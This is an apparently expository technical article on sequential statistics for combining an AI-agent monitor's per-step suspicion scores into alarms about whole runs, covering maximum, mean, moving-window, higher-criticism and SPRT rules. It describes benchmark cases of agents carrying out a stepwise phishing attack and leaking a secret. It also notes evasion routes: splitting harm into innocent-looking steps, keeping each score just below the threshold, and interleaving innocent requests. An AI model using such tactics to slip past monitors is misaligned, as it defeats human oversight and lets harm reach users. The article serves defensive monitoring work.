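# Sequential statistics for turning per-step suspicion scores into alarms about whole AI agent runs

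## Step scores, trajectories and alarms

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it takes an action, such as running a command or sending an email, receives the result, and chooses the next action. Developers can pair an agent with a monitor, a second system that scores each action by how suspicious it looks. A busy deployment produces far more scores than people can review, so developers need a rule for when a sequence of scores should prompt a call to a human. Statisticians have studied such rules, known as sequential analysis, since the 1940s, at first mostly for factory inspection. The choice of rule matters most when harm builds up slowly, because then there may be no single score that stands out.

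A *trajectory* is one complete run of an agent on a task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) divides a trajectory into ordered steps, each with a thought, an action and the resulting observation from the environment. Agents in that paper averaged 10 steps on BixBench (scientific tasks), 28 on SWE-bench (software tasks) and 33 on TerminalBench (command-line tasks), and the longest runs reached 200. A *step score* is the number a monitor gives one action, message or token (a word or piece of a word), and higher scores mean greater suspicion. A *deployment* is all the trajectories of one system over some period.

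*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a synthetic run of 72 messages, numbered from 0, in which a user leads an agent through a phishing attack one small request at a time. The agent looks up a company's employee portal. At message 14 it drafts an email to staff in the voice of the IT department, and a little later it opens an email account under the name ITemp. At message 25 it sets out to send the email to employees. Replies containing passwords come back, and the agent saves them in a file called cred.csv and logs in to the portal. At message 68 it emails the stolen data to the attacker. Between these steps, the user makes innocent requests on other subjects. Several of the early steps could be ordinary IT work.

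### Where the scores come from

The most direct way to score a step is to ask another language model. This judge receives the agent's latest action, with or without the history before it, and returns a number. Pramod and colleagues use a scale from 1 to 10 and, for most of their judges, average five answers to the same question. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) scores a whole planned sequence of steps at once on a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 means certainty that nothing warrants suspicion, 50 means having no idea, and 100 means certainty that the agent has done something unacceptable. Developers also fine-tune similar models, called process-reward models, to predict whether each step of a piece of work is correct. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of score. Its scores run from bad to good, so a monitor for harm would have to reverse them.

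An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input instead of the text. Activations are the long lists of internal numbers the model computes for every token it handles. In the simplest case, the probe's score is a weighted sum of the activations, converted to a number between 0 and 1. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the model computes its activations anyway, so the probe is the only added cost, whereas a judge of comparable ability running on all traffic could double the bill. A probe can also produce its score before the agent starts to reply. The main probe in Raghav (2026), *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, does this by using the activations at the last token of the agent's input.

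Anomaly detection measures how far an agent's logs depart from normal. According to the review *LLM4Log* (2026), detectors usually split the logs into sessions or windows, encode each one, and compute an anomaly score or label from the encoding. *TraceAegis* (2025) needs only the tool calls, with their inputs, outputs and order, which an operator can record at the network gateway without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. A high anomaly score means that the behaviour is unusual, but unusual behaviour is often innocent.

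So a "7" from a judge, a 0.7 from a probe and a large anomaly score mean different things. This matters less for the statistics than one might expect, because an alarm rule depends mainly on the *benign distribution*, which is how the scores, or some quantity built from them, vary when nothing is wrong.

### Why the decision concerns the whole run

Someone has to investigate each alarm, and a reviewer usually has to read the surrounding steps to judge one odd step. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, compare agent monitoring with computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. Alarms on single steps would push agent monitoring toward the same problems.

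Single steps can also be uninformative. For *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built 2,653 tasks in which a harmful goal is split into steps that each look legitimate. They gave the task descriptions to four guard models, classifiers trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Given only the first step, each model flagged fewer than 5% of the cases. Given all the steps joined, the best model flagged 27%, which is still poor, but the improvement came entirely from seeing more of the sequence.

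A bad search result can lead to a bad tool call and then to a bad answer. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) shows that controlling the risk visible in the final answer does not by itself control the risk of the whole trajectory, so it combines the step scores into one number that is large when any important step looks risky.

An *aggregation rule* combines many step scores into one number to compare with a threshold. The simplest rule takes the maximum, which amounts to raising an alarm as soon as any step score reaches the threshold. Others average the scores over the whole run or a moving window, or add up evidence as the run goes on. Harm can be *concentrated*, showing strongly in one or a few steps, or *spread*, showing weakly in many.

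### Counting false alarms

A false positive is an alarm about benign work, and its rate can be measured per step, per trajectory or per day. The per-step rate is the share of benign steps that cross the threshold. The per-trajectory rate is the share of benign trajectories that raise at least one alarm. Sadhuka and colleagues define it as the probability that the monitored quantity ever exceeds the threshold, however long the run is. The number of false alarms per day reflects the burden on reviewers most directly.

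Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, sets out how the first two are related. If a benign run offers *n* chances for an alarm, each with probability *p*, and the chances are independent, then the probability of at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If alarms are independent, a per-step rate of 5% gives a 22.6% chance of at least one alarm in a run of 5 steps, 40.1% in 10 and 64.2% in 20. Without independence, the chance can lie anywhere between *p*, when the alarms all fall in the same runs, and *np* (or 1, if that is smaller), when no two alarms share a run. Raghav compared the independence prediction with the actual rate for an agent that another agent pressed to reveal a secret. Episodes in which the agent refused throughout had a median of 23 scored calls to the model. At a nominal rate of 5% per call, about 69% of those episodes would have at least one flag if flags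 were independent. The actual share was 59%, since flags tended to cluster in the same episodes.

Which false-positive rate to control depends on what an alarm triggers. Raghav notes that if each flag sends a single call to a reviewer, the per-call rate determines the reviewer's workload, but if a flag halts the agent, the relevant rate is how often an episode contains any flag. The second case applies to alarms about whole runs, where the unqualified term *false-positive rate* means the per-trajectory rate.

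Some streams have no natural end, such as when a monitor follows a deployment for months. Measuring false alarms as a share of trajectories is awkward for these streams, so statisticians use the *average run length*, which is the expected number of steps until a false alarm when nothing changes. If steps are independent and each crosses the threshold with probability *p*, the average run length is 1/*p*.

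Suppose a system runs 10,000 trajectories a day with 100 steps each, producing a million step scores. Assume also that the steps are independent, nearly all of the work is benign, and a single step scoring over the threshold raises an alarm.

| Benign steps over the threshold | Average run length, in steps | Benign trajectories with an alarm | Trajectories falsely flagged per day |
|---|---|---|---|
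| 5% | 20 | 99.4% | 9,941 |
| 1% | 100 | 63.4% | 6,340 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.5% | 952 |
| 0.001% | 100,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

A monitor that is wrong about one benign step in a thousand sounds accurate, and it would send reviewers 952 innocent runs a day.

### Counting successes

The *detection rate* is the share of harmful trajectories that raise an alarm, and *precision* is the share of alarms that are correct. The two can differ widely. At one threshold, Raghav's probe caught 31 of 38 calls that leaked the secret, but only 24% of the calls it flagged were leaks. Precision also depends on how common harm is. Benchmark designers set that frequency far above its level in real use, so Pramod and colleagues instead report the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate.

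Papers on monitors often summarize performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a random harmful run scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes monitors easy to compare, but it can hide how many harmful runs a monitor would catch at the threshold an operator would use. If a monitor scores every harmful run above 95% of the benign runs and below the other 5%, its AUROC is 0.95. But a threshold strict enough to flag only one benign run in a thousand would be higher than every harmful run's score, so the monitor would catch none of them.

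Timing is a separate matter. *Detection delay* is the number of steps between the start of harm and the alarm, and measuring it takes a convention about where harm starts and which alarms count:

- *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which monitors streams of dialogue turns, treats any alarm before the change as false and an alarm up to 33 turns after it as a detection.
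- De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, mark the first token of a failure as its onset, and for a response that does go on to fail they count an earlier alarm as a warning, the most useful kind.
- Pramod and colleagues give credit only if the first alarm falls between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the execution of the overall goal. In the phishing run that means messages 25 to 68.

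An alarm at message 20 of that run, when the user asks for the email account, would be false under the first convention if the change is placed at message 25. It would be a success under the second convention, and early, with no credit, under the third. Before comparing delays from different papers, a reader has to check which convention each paper uses. The comparison is even harder when harm is spread over several steps, because the harm may have no clear first step.

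### From an audit budget to a threshold

The *audit budget* is the number of alarms that people can investigate in a given time. Suppose that the reviewers of the system above can absorb ten false alarms a day. Dividing by the number of trajectories gives the permitted false-positive rate:

10 / 10,000 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

The division treats all 10,000 trajectories as benign. Real detections also take up reviewers' time, but Pramod and colleagues observe that a budget for all flagged traffic and a budget for benign traffic coincide when misuse is rare. The permitted rate also depends on volume. If the system grows to 100,000 trajectories a day and the team stays the same size, the rate falls to 0.01%.

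A false alarm rate of 0.1% is strict by the standards of current research. Pramod and colleagues allow 10%, Gao sets thresholds for 5% and 10%, and De Negri and colleagues set them for 1%, 5% and 10%. In the example system, 10% would mean a thousand false alarms a day. Detection rates measured at these higher false alarm rates are weak evidence of what the same monitors would catch at 0.1%.

What a rule detects also depends on how the scores behave. In the example, benign step scores are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about 95% of them lie between −2 and 2. A harmful trajectory takes one of two forms. Concentrated harm raises the mean score by 6 in only one of the 100 steps, while spread harm raises it by 0.5 in all of them. The step that carries concentrated harm scores higher than a random benign step practically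 every time. A step in a spread-harm run does so only about 64% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected by chance, but the run has 100 such steps.

Sadhuka and colleagues stress that in real runs the scores within a trajectory generally depend on one another, and the clustering in Raghav's episodes is an example. A judge's scores are also coarse rather than continuous. If 1% of benign runs get the highest possible score, every threshold that flags anything flags at least 1% of benign runs, so a smaller false-alarm budget cannot be met. Runs vary in length too. At a per-step false-alarm rate of 0.001%, a benign run of 10 steps has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm and one of 200 steps has a 0.2% chance, so under a single per-step threshold most of the false-alarm budget goes to long tasks. The fixed length of 100 steps is well above the benchmark averages but within the range that agents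 already reach.

Four kinds of evidence can help in choosing a rule. Theory gives exact answers for cases like this example, but they are only as reliable as its assumptions. In controlled experiments, researchers plant or label the harm, so they know which runs are harmful and can measure detection rates directly, but the harm is usually staged and much more common than in real use. Records of deployed monitoring show how many alarms real traffic produces and what reviewers do with them, but they seldom yield a detection rate because harmful runs that raise no alarm usually go unrecorded. Medicine has case records of sequential alarms on real harm that accumulated slowly, one patient at a time, with outcomes that doctors could later check, though these records apply to agents only by analogy.

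## Theory: what the maximum, the mean and moving averages can detect

The aggregation rule decides which shapes of harm can raise an alarm. When step scores behave as simply as those in the example, the detection rates follow from a few lines of arithmetic. The simplest rules apply one fixed formula to the scores *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ of a run:

- The maximum is the highest of the *n* scores.
- The mean is (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n*.
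- The top-*k* average is the mean of the *k* highest scores. It equals the maximum when *k* = 1 and the mean when *k* = *n*.
- A high percentile is the *k*-th highest score on its own. In a run of 100 steps, the fifth-highest score is roughly the 95th percentile.
- The maximum of a moving average is the highest value of (*x*ⱼ₊₁ + *x*ⱼ₊₂ + … + *x*ⱼ₊ₘ) / *m* anywhere in the run, where *m* is the length of the window.
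- The exponential moving average is *E*ⱼ = λ*x*ⱼ + (1 − λ)*E*ⱼ₋₁, which starts from the benign mean and gives old scores less and less weight. The rule raises an alarm if any *E*ⱼ reaches the threshold.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, aggregated token scores by taking the mean, the maximum or the maximum of a 40-token moving average. They also tried an average that gives high-scoring tokens more weight, a compromise between the mean and the maximum. Other probes use only the last token's score, which *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares with the maximum and the mean.

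### One very bad step, or a hundred slightly bad ones

In the example, the permitted false-positive rate for a run of 100 benign steps is 0.1%. If the steps are independent, each can cross the maximum rule's threshold with a probability of about 0.001%, which puts the threshold at about 4.26. Li and Fithian (2020) point out in *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* that dividing the permitted rate by the number of steps gives a threshold that keeps the false-positive rate within the limit however the steps depend on each other. Here the two thresholds agree to several decimal places.

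Dividing the sum of the scores by √*n* instead of *n* gives the standardised mean, which has a standard normal distribution in benign runs of any length. Its threshold at 0.1% is 3.09, which corresponds to an ordinary mean of 0.309 in a run of 100 steps.

Concentrated harm raises one step's expected score to 6. That step's score exceeds 4.26 with probability Φ(6 − 4.26), or 96%, where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below *z*. But the same harm adds only 6 to the sum of the scores, which has a standard deviation of 10 in benign runs, so the standardised mean rises by 0.6 and exceeds its threshold in 0.6% of runs with this harm.

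Spread harm reverses the result. It adds 0.5 to each of 100 steps, which raises the sum by 50 and the standardised mean by 5. The mean rule therefore has a detection rate of Φ(5 − 3.09), or 97%. The maximum rule detects only about 0.8% of such runs, because each of the 100 steps has about a 0.008% chance of exceeding its expected score by the required 3.76. No other rule with the same false-positive rate can detect this form of harm more often than the mean rule, because the relative probability of the scores under spread harm and under benign behaviour depends only on their mean.

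Real harm can also fall between these extremes, so the table also includes a case in which harm raises the scores of ten steps by 2 each.

| Rule | Threshold | One step higher by 6 | Ten steps higher by 2 | All 100 steps higher by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 4.26 | 96% | 11% | 0.8% |
| Fifth-highest score | 2.43 | 0.7% | 37% | 13% |
| Standardised mean | 3.09 | 0.6% | 14% | 97% |

The percentile rule does best on the ten-step case, though 37% is still poor. It fails on concentrated harm because one extreme score cannot raise the fifth-highest score by much. The top-five average responds to both kinds of harm. It is about 2.0 in a typical benign run, about 2.9 with concentrated harm and about 2.5 with spread harm. The maximum responds more strongly to concentrated harm, rising from about 2.5 to 6.

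### Longer runs

If the trajectory has 10,000 steps and the false-positive rate stays at 0.1%, the maximum's threshold rises to about 5.2. The increase is small for a hundredfold longer run because very high scores are so rare under a normal distribution. The highest of *n* benign scores tends to lie near √(2 ln *n*), which grows very slowly. The single step that scores 6 on average now crosses the threshold 79% of the time instead of 96%.

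The mean loses far more. One bad step adds 6 to a sum with a standard deviation of 100, so the standardised mean moves by 0.06. The detection rate is 0.12%, almost the same as the false-positive rate. For the mean to catch a single bad step 96% of the time, that step would have to score about 48 in a run of 100 steps and about 480 in one of 10,000.

Persistent harm, however, becomes easier to detect in longer runs. Over 10,000 steps, an increase of 0.05 in each step's score moves the standardised mean by 5 and gives the same 97% detection rate as an increase of 0.5 did over 100 steps. But an innocent task whose scores run 0.05 higher than usual moves the mean by the same amount, so a test on the mean would flag 97% of those runs too. Longer runs therefore require operators to know more precisely what benign scores look like.

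### How many steps the harm touches

Statisticians call a signal sparse if it affects a small share of the observations and dense if it affects many. Suppose harm raises the scores of *s* of the *n* steps by the same amount μ. The standardised mean then rises by *s*μ/√*n*. If μ is well above √(2 log *n*), the affected steps stand out from the highest benign scores and the harm is easy to detect. For a smaller μ, the shift in the standardised mean shrinks toward zero in long runs unless *s* grows at least about as fast as √*n*. The mean therefore stops being useful when harm affects fewer than roughly √*n* steps, which is 10 in a run of 100 and 100 in a run of 10,000.

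Transforming the scores before summing them does little to change this. Squaring gives high scores more weight, but *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) shows that a single affected score among *n* must still reach the order of *n*^(1/4) to be detected, compared with √(2 log *n*) for the maximum. With 10,000 scores, that is 10 compared with 4.3. Fisher's method, a classical way of combining tests, adds up the logarithms of their *p*-values, where a step's *p*-value is the probability that a benign step would score at least as high. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) proves that this method also fails when the signal is this sparse and μ is no more than √(2 log *n*).

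The exact limit comes from the statistician Ingster, whose result Donoho and Jin restate. Write the number of affected steps as *s* = *n*^(1−β), so that a larger β means sparser harm, and write the shift as μ = √(2*r* log *n*). The smallest detectable *r* is then

ρ\*(β) = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4,

ρ\*(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1.

If *r* is above this boundary, some rule has false-positive and miss rates that both go to zero as runs get longer, and if *r* is below it, every rule ends up no better than guessing. For the maximum, the boundary is (1 − √(1 − β))² for all β between 1/2 and 1. The maximum is therefore as good as any rule when β is at least 3/4, which means about *n*^(1/4) affected steps or fewer. When the number of affected steps is between *n*^(1/4) and √*n*, the maximum needs a larger *r* than the best rule does.

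| Affected steps | In a run of 100 | In a run of 10,000 | Simple rule that reaches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than *n*^(1/4) | up to 3 | up to 10 | Maximum |
| Between *n*^(1/4) and √*n* | 3 to 10 | 10 to 100 | Neither maximum nor mean |
| More than √*n* | over 10 | over 100 | Mean |

In the middle band, the maximum can be only modestly worse than the best possible rule. With 40 affected steps out of 10,000, the formulas give a smallest detectable shift of 1.36 for the best possible rule and 1.58 for the maximum. The formulas describe a limit as *n* grows, so these figures are only a guide for any particular run.

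### Higher criticism

Harm in the middle band produces extra moderately high scores, but too few to move the mean and none high enough to exceed the benign maximum. A rule called higher criticism tests for this surplus. The statistician John Tukey introduced it with a story about a young researcher who runs 250 tests and is pleased to find 11 significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would give 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring the difference between the observed and expected share of significant tests in standard deviations. The result is −0.43 in the story, and he proposed treating values of about 2 or more as evidence of a real effect.

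Donoho and Jin apply the same comparison at every significance level and keep the largest value. For step scores, the procedure is to convert each score to its *p*-value, sort the *p*-values from smallest to largest as *p*₍₁₎, *p*₍₂₎, …, and compute

HC = the maximum over *i* ≤ *n*/2 of √*n* (*i*/*n* − *p*₍ᵢ₎) / √(*p*₍ᵢ₎(1 − *p*₍ᵢ₎)).

They prove that when β is over 1/2, this rule detects everything above Ingster's boundary without advance knowledge of how many steps are affected or how strongly. The proof also shows, surprisingly, that when the shift is small (*r* below 1/4), the most informative place to count scores in very long runs is around 2μ, although affected scores are most common around μ. Few affected steps score that high, but benign steps do so far more rarely.

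The original HC formula works poorly at strict false-positive rates because a single tiny *p*-value can make HC enormous. In benign runs, the probability that the smallest *p*-value alone pushes HC above a large value *t* is about 1/*t*², so a false-positive rate of 0.1% requires a threshold of around 30. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014), a later review, confirms this in simulations with 1,000 to 125,000 tests. One step can reach that threshold by itself only if its *p*-value is about 0.001/*n*, which the maximum rule already requires. At any other level, the surplus would have to be about 30 standard deviations, so at this false-positive rate the original version adds little to the maximum rule.

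The usual fix is to leave out *p*-values below 1/*n*, which lowers the threshold to about 5. But the modified rule has almost no power against one or two extreme scores, as Li and Fithian note, so it would miss harm concentrated in one or two steps.

In a setting Donoho and Jin simulated, harm adds 2.04 to 1,000 of a million step scores, the number the example deployment produces in a day. If operators accept a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per day, the maximum would catch such a day about 4% of the time and the mean about 15%. Counting the scores above 3.4 would trigger an alarm nearly 40% of the time. A benign day has about 337 such scores, with a standard deviation of 18, and the harm adds an average of 86, or 4.7 standard deviations, which is just short of the threshold of 5. Checking the other levels as well can only raise the chance of an alarm.

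The alarm would be hard to act on, though, because higher criticism tests whether anything is wrong but does not identify the affected steps. Reviewers would start with about 420 high-scoring steps, four-fifths of them harmless.

### Equal strength, independence and large numbers

Ingster's boundary assumes that every affected step shifts by the same amount. Li and Fithian instead draw the shifts from a distribution. If its tail is no lighter than that of a normal distribution, then under mild conditions the maximum reaches the best possible boundary for all β above 1/2, so it is no longer at a disadvantage in the middle band. When the shifts vary, a few affected steps are likely to shift much more than the rest, and the maximum can detect the change from just one of them.

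Harmful steps in an agent run probably vary in strength in this way. In the phishing run, a decent monitor should score emailing stolen passwords to the attacker clearly higher than looking up the employee portal. The equal-strength theory may therefore underestimate how well the maximum detects ordinary misuse. If an attacker knew the threshold and kept every step's score just below it, the strengths would be much closer to equal.

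The theory also assumes independent scores. The maximum is fairly robust to violations of this assumption, since a threshold based on 0.1% divided by *n* is valid under any dependence. Higher criticism is fragile. According to Li and Fithian, even slight correlations can raise its false-positive rate far above the intended one. The mean is also affected, because positive correlation makes the sum of benign scores vary more than it would under the √*n* formula. When scores are correlated, thresholds should be based on real benign runs rather than these formulas.

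Finally, convergence to the limit can be extremely slow. Donoho and Jin give a case with about √*n* affected steps and *r* = 0.05, which is above the boundary and so counts as detectable. The surplus averages only 1.6 standard deviations at a million observations and 2.3 at ten billion, still below the 2.5 that higher criticism typically reaches by chance. For runs of a few hundred steps, direct calculations like those in the first table are a better guide than the boundary.

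### Matching the window to the harm

None of the rules in that table uses the order of the steps. If the ten affected steps come one after another, a moving average can use that fact. Standardise each window by dividing its sum by √*m*, so that every window has a standard normal distribution in benign runs. A run of 100 steps has at most 100 windows of any given length, so a threshold of 4.26 keeps the false-positive rate within 0.1% whichever length the developer picks. If harm adds μ to each of *l* consecutive steps, the best-placed window moves by

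μ × (the smaller of *m* and *l*) / √*m*.

A window that is too short misses some of the harmful steps, and one that is too long adds noise from benign steps. Both mistakes weaken detection about equally in this formula, as the ten-step case shows.

| Window length | Shift in the best-placed window, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.0 |

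A moving average with a window of 10 detects at least 98% of cases, compared with 11% for the maximum and 14% for the mean, at the two ends of the table. But it detects the original forms of harm poorly. Raising one step's score by 6 shifts the window's average by 1.9 standard deviations, and raising 100 steps' scores by 0.5 each shifts it by 1.6.

An exponential moving average has a similar weakness. With λ = 0.1, it varies as much in benign runs as a plain average of 19 steps. Concentrated harm raises it by 2.6 standard deviations and spread harm by at most 2.2, but its threshold is a little over 4 standard deviations. This kind of smoothing therefore misses most of the harm that the maximum or the mean would catch.

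Matching the window's length to the harm's duration is consistent with known results for the shortest and longest changes. *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection* (2017) notes that a threshold on single observations is optimal for a change that lasts one step, and that the cumulative sum, which adds up evidence over time, is optimal for a change that never ends. A window of *m* steps is a natural choice for a change that lasts *m* steps, but no one has proved that it is the best one.

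*Online change-point detection for a transient change* (Noonan, 2021) measures how detection suffers when the window length doesn't match the length of the shift, using a shift of one standard deviation lasting 10 steps. All the rules had an average run length of 500 steps. Among windows of 5 to 20 steps, the detection rate peaked at 10, where the single window beat both the cumulative sum and a rule that tried every length from 5 to 20. The ranking changed away from that peak, and Noonan recommends trying a range of lengths unless the developer happens to have chosen nearly the right one. However, the multi-length rule in this comparison must be given the size of the shift in advance, unlike the single window.

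Longer windows also raise fewer false alarms at the same standardised threshold. With a threshold of 3.5, Noonan's simulations give an average run length before a false alarm of about 7,700 steps for a window of 10 and 24,000 for a window of 50. Successive long windows share more of their steps, so a stream of a given length offers fewer separate chances for a false alarm.

Because of this difference, a detector can search over all window lengths and lose little power. A *scan* computes the standardised sum for every window of every length and keeps the highest. According to *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* (Walther, 2021), the usual version applies one threshold to all windows and so loses power on long ones. In a benign run of *n* steps, the highest value among windows of length *m* lies near √(2 log(*n*/*m*)), but the single-step windows raise the common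 threshold to about √(2 log *n*). Giving each length its own threshold recovers most of the lost power. In a run of 10,000 steps with a harmful stretch of 1,000, the large-sample formulas put the smallest detectable shift at about 0.14 with the common threshold and 0.07 with the adjusted one, the same as if the developer had known the correct length in advance.

This advantage is smaller in finite samples. Walther reports that the simplest adjustment overcorrects and loses power on very short windows, where concentrated harm would appear. An alternative groups windows into blocks by length, each covering a factor of two, and divides the false-positive rate among the blocks, from shortest to longest, in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A run of 100 steps needs seven blocks. Single steps then get 39% of the 0.1% false-positive rate, which sets their threshold at 4.47, and the rule still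 catches concentrated harm 94% of the time.

The thresholds based on √(2 log(*n*/*m*)) also assume that scores are normally distributed. *At the edge of Donsker's Theorem* (2025) proves that noise with only slightly heavier tails invalidates them, and there is no reason to expect normal tails from a judge that scores from 1 to 10. *Calibrating the scan statistic* (2020) gives a version that divides the false-positive rate among a small, well-chosen set of windows. It works with any distribution of benign scores, if the developer knows that distribution.

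All window rules depend on the harmful steps being close together. In the phishing run, the user places innocent requests between the harmful ones. If every second step is innocent, ten harmful steps are spread over about twenty, and the shift in the best window falls from 6.3 to roughly 4.5. Higher criticism and the percentile rule ignore order, so such padding doesn't weaken them unless it also makes the run longer.

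### Several rules under one false-positive rate

A developer who doesn't know what form harm will take can run several rules at once. The combined false-positive rate is at most the sum of the rules' individual rates, so the simplest approach is to divide the permitted rate between them. Li and Fithian tested a hybrid that gives half the rate to the maximum and half to the sum of squared scores. In simulations with 50,000 scores, a 5% false-positive rate and signal strengths with exponential tails, the hybrid matched or beat higher criticism at every level of sparsity they tried.

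In the example, the maximum and the mean would each be allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, which raises the maximum's threshold from 4.26 to 4.42 and the mean's from 3.09 to 3.29.

| Rules sharing the 0.1% | Concentrated harm caught by the maximum | Spread harm caught by the mean |
|---|---|---|
| One | 96% | 97% |
| Two | 94% | 96% |
| Ten | 89% | 90% |

Adding the second rule lowers detection of the form of harm that the first rule handles well by about two percentage points, and raises detection of the other form from under 1% to about 95%. Even ten rules would reduce detection only modestly, because halving a tiny tail probability raises a normal threshold only slightly. If the scores had heavier tails, splitting the false-alarm rate among rules would raise the thresholds more.

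When a rule shares the false-positive rate with one other rule, it also loses more detection on harm that it catches only some of the time. If the rule on its own would catch some weaker form of harm half the time, sharing lowers that to about 44% for the maximum and 42% for the mean.

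## Theory: adding up evidence with sequential tests and cumulative sums

The mean score is the best rule for harm that covers a whole run, but it can't raise an alarm until the run is over. If harm begins partway through, the benign steps before it also lower the mean. Sequential rules update a running total after every step and raise an alarm as soon as the total reaches a threshold.

### Weighing each score

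The ideal weight for a score is its *log-likelihood ratio*, the logarithm of how much more probable the score is under harm than under benign behaviour. If *f*₀ is the probability density of benign scores and *f*₁ the density of harmful ones, a score *x* has the log-likelihood ratio

*Z* = log(*f*₁(*x*) / *f*₀(*x*)),

with natural logarithms here and below. For normal scores with a standard deviation of 1 and a harmful shift of μ, this simplifies to *Z* = μ*x* − μ²/2. With the example's spread harm, where μ = 0.5,

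*Z* = 0.5*x* − 0.125.

A score of 2 contributes 0.875, because it is e^0.875, or about 2.4, times as probable under harm as under no harm. A score of 0.25 contributes nothing, and lower scores are evidence against harm. If the steps are independent, the likelihood ratio of a whole run is the product of the ratios of its steps, so its logarithm is the sum of the *Z*s.

On average the sum rises by 0.125 per step in a harmful run and falls by 0.125 per step in a benign one. Each step's contribution has a standard deviation of 0.5, four times the size of its average, so a handful of steps is weak evidence of whether a run is harmful.

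### Wald's two boundaries

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT). The test adds each step's log-likelihood ratio to a running sum until the sum reaches an upper boundary, log *A*, or a lower boundary, log *B*. The monitor raises an alarm at the upper boundary and accepts the run as benign at the lower one.

The boundaries follow from the error rates a developer is willing to tolerate. Let α be the false-positive rate and β the share of harmful runs that the test misses. Every sequence of scores that ends in an alarm is at least *A* times as probable under harm as under benign behaviour. Adding up the probabilities of all such sequences gives 1 − β ≥ *A*α. The same argument at the lower boundary gives β ≤ (1 − α)*B*. Wald's approximation treats both inequalities as equalities, so that

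*A* = (1 − β)/α and *B* = β/(1 − α).

For a 0.1% false-positive rate and 90% detection, *A* is 900 and *B* is about 0.1. The monitor raises an alarm when the scores so far are 900 times as probable under harm as under normal behavior, and it accepts the run when they are a tenth as probable. On the log scale, the boundaries are 6.80 and −2.30. The upper boundary is further from zero because the developer tolerates far fewer false alarms than misses.

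The expected number of steps comes from Wald's identity: the expected final sum equals the expected number of steps times the expected contribution of one step. If the sum stops exactly on a boundary, then

- a harmful run takes (0.9 × 6.80 − 0.1 × 2.30) / 0.125, or about 47 steps on average;
- a benign run takes (0.999 × 2.30 − 0.001 × 6.80) / 0.125, or about 18 steps on average.

A test with a fixed number of steps *n* and the same error rates requires 0.5√*n* = 3.09 + 1.28, so *n* is about 76. The SPRT therefore uses over a third fewer steps on harmful runs and three-quarters fewer on benign ones.

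These formulas ignore overshoot, the small amount by which the last step usually carries the sum past the boundary. David Siegmund's standard correction estimates the average overshoot at about 0.29 in the example. With this correction, the test is estimated to take about 51 steps on harmful runs and 21 on benign ones, and its errors are rarer than planned, with a false-positive rate near 0.08% and a miss rate near 7.5%. Lorden's inequality, reviewed in *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), guarantees that the average overshoot is at most the expected square of the positive part of *Z*, divided by the expected value of *Z*. Here that limit is about 1.5, or 12 steps, well above the estimate of 0.29.

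### The optimality theorem and its conditions

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer steps on average, for either harmful or benign runs. Lecture notes from MIT, *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), call this result unexpectedly strong, because one might expect another test to save steps on harmful runs by using more on benign ones.

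The theorem assumes that the scores are independent and that every score in a run comes from the same distribution, either exactly *f*₀ or exactly *f*₁. It applies to the average number of steps, not to the chance of catching spread harm by the end of a fixed run, for which the mean is still best.

When the true shift lies between the two hypotheses, the SPRT can be slow. If the shift is 0.25, half the size the test is built for, the sum has no average drift up or down. Ignoring overshoot, the example's test then takes about 63 steps on average and raises an alarm in only a quarter of runs. With both error rates at 0.1%, it would take 191 steps on average, compared with 153 for a fixed-length test. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe a remedy by the statistician Gary Lorden, the 2-SPRT, which combines two one-sided tests and comes very close to the smallest possible average number of steps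 at a chosen intermediate shift.

The monitor can get most of the benefit without updating the sum after every step. Lorden proved in 1983 that a test with at most three checks can match the SPRT's average number of steps as the error rates go to zero. Two checks are enough only if log(1/α) and log(1/β), each divided by the average evidence per step under the matching hypothesis, are about equal. In the example, the logs are 6.9 and 2.3 and both are divided by 0.125, so a third check may be necessary. This matters to developers whose judge model is expensive, although the proof gives little information about how close three checks come to the SPRT at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

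### When the run ends first

An agent may finish its task before the sum reaches either boundary. The chance of this falls exponentially with the length of the run, but in the example, about 6% of harmful runs and 0.6% of benign ones would still be undecided after 100 steps.

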